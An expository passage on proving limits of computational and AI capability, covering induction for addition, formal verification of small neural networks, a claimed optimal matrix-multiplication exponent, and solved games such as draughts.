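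Therefore, if the program has the right digits and carry after some number of columns, it will also have them after the next one. It starts correctly, with no digits and a carry of zero, so it is right after one column, after two, and after any number. This argument, called induction, extends the 200 checked cases to infinitely many sums. The conclusion applies to the method, since an actual computer will run out of memory if the numbers are long enough.

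The same kind of proof can work for a small neural network. In binary addition, each column contains two digits and a carry, all 0 or 1. One artificial neuron outputs 1 if at least two of the three are 1, which gives the new carry. Another adds the three, subtracts twice the new carry and outputs the result, which is the column's digit in the sum. For 1 + 1 + 1, the new carry is 1 and the digit is 3 − 2 = 1. Each column has only eight possible inputs to check, and if the network handles one column after another, induction covers numbers of any length.

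A trained network's weights usually contain no visible rule to which someone could apply induction, and a network that has passed tests on hundred-digit sums has faced only some of about 10^200 possible questions. Researchers have nevertheless proved some things about small trained networks. Wu and colleagues cite Katz and colleagues, who in 2017 presented a program for such proofs and applied it to networks of 300 neurons that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. A proof of this kind covers every combination of speeds, distances and angles within a stated range, which no sample could. Because the range is limited, the proof can support a claim up to a stated limit but not a claim about tasks of unlimited difficulty.

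In 2024 Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each network had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. Understanding a network better made shorter proofs possible, but the unexplained parts added up and weakened the guarantees. Language models are vastly larger, and a proof would need an exact definition of success, which nobody has for most of what they do.

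For some tasks, we can tell from how the system works that it must have a ceiling. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so some numbers are too long for it to add unaided. It could instead write and run an addition program. The proof by induction would then cover the program, but not the model's copying of the digits into it.

### Tasks with a best possible result

For some tasks, there is a proof of the best possible result, so an evaluator can establish that a system has reached it. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in the schoolbook way takes about n³ steps. Over several decades, researchers reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the minimum to be 2. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November, it released an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent.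 For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the new method takes a billion steps, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method.

Before the November proof, an evaluator who expected the answer to be 2 would have thought that the new method could be improved. Now the evaluator knows that no system, however capable, will find a better exponent. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, so, as with the Riemann hypothesis, the evaluator has to understand only the statement. The proof doesn't mean that the method is the fastest in practice. A method that takes 10 × n^2.25 steps would be a hundred times faster than one that takes 1,000 × n^2.25, though both would have the best exponent.

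Reaching such an optimum is also little evidence of how much further the system's ability extends, because a far stronger system would get the same result, as on any saturated test.

Games provide similar cases. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts, on the 64-square board, ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. A program that can never lose from the opening position therefore achieves the best result any player can guarantee. To establish that a program can never lose, an evaluator must check its replies to every possible line of play, because even a program with a 1 per cent chance of losing each game could play 300 games without a loss. A program that can never lose may still win less often than another against opponents who make mistakes.

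In chess, tables list the result of perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces. A beginner can use them to check whether a program's move throws away a win, but no such table exists for the full game.
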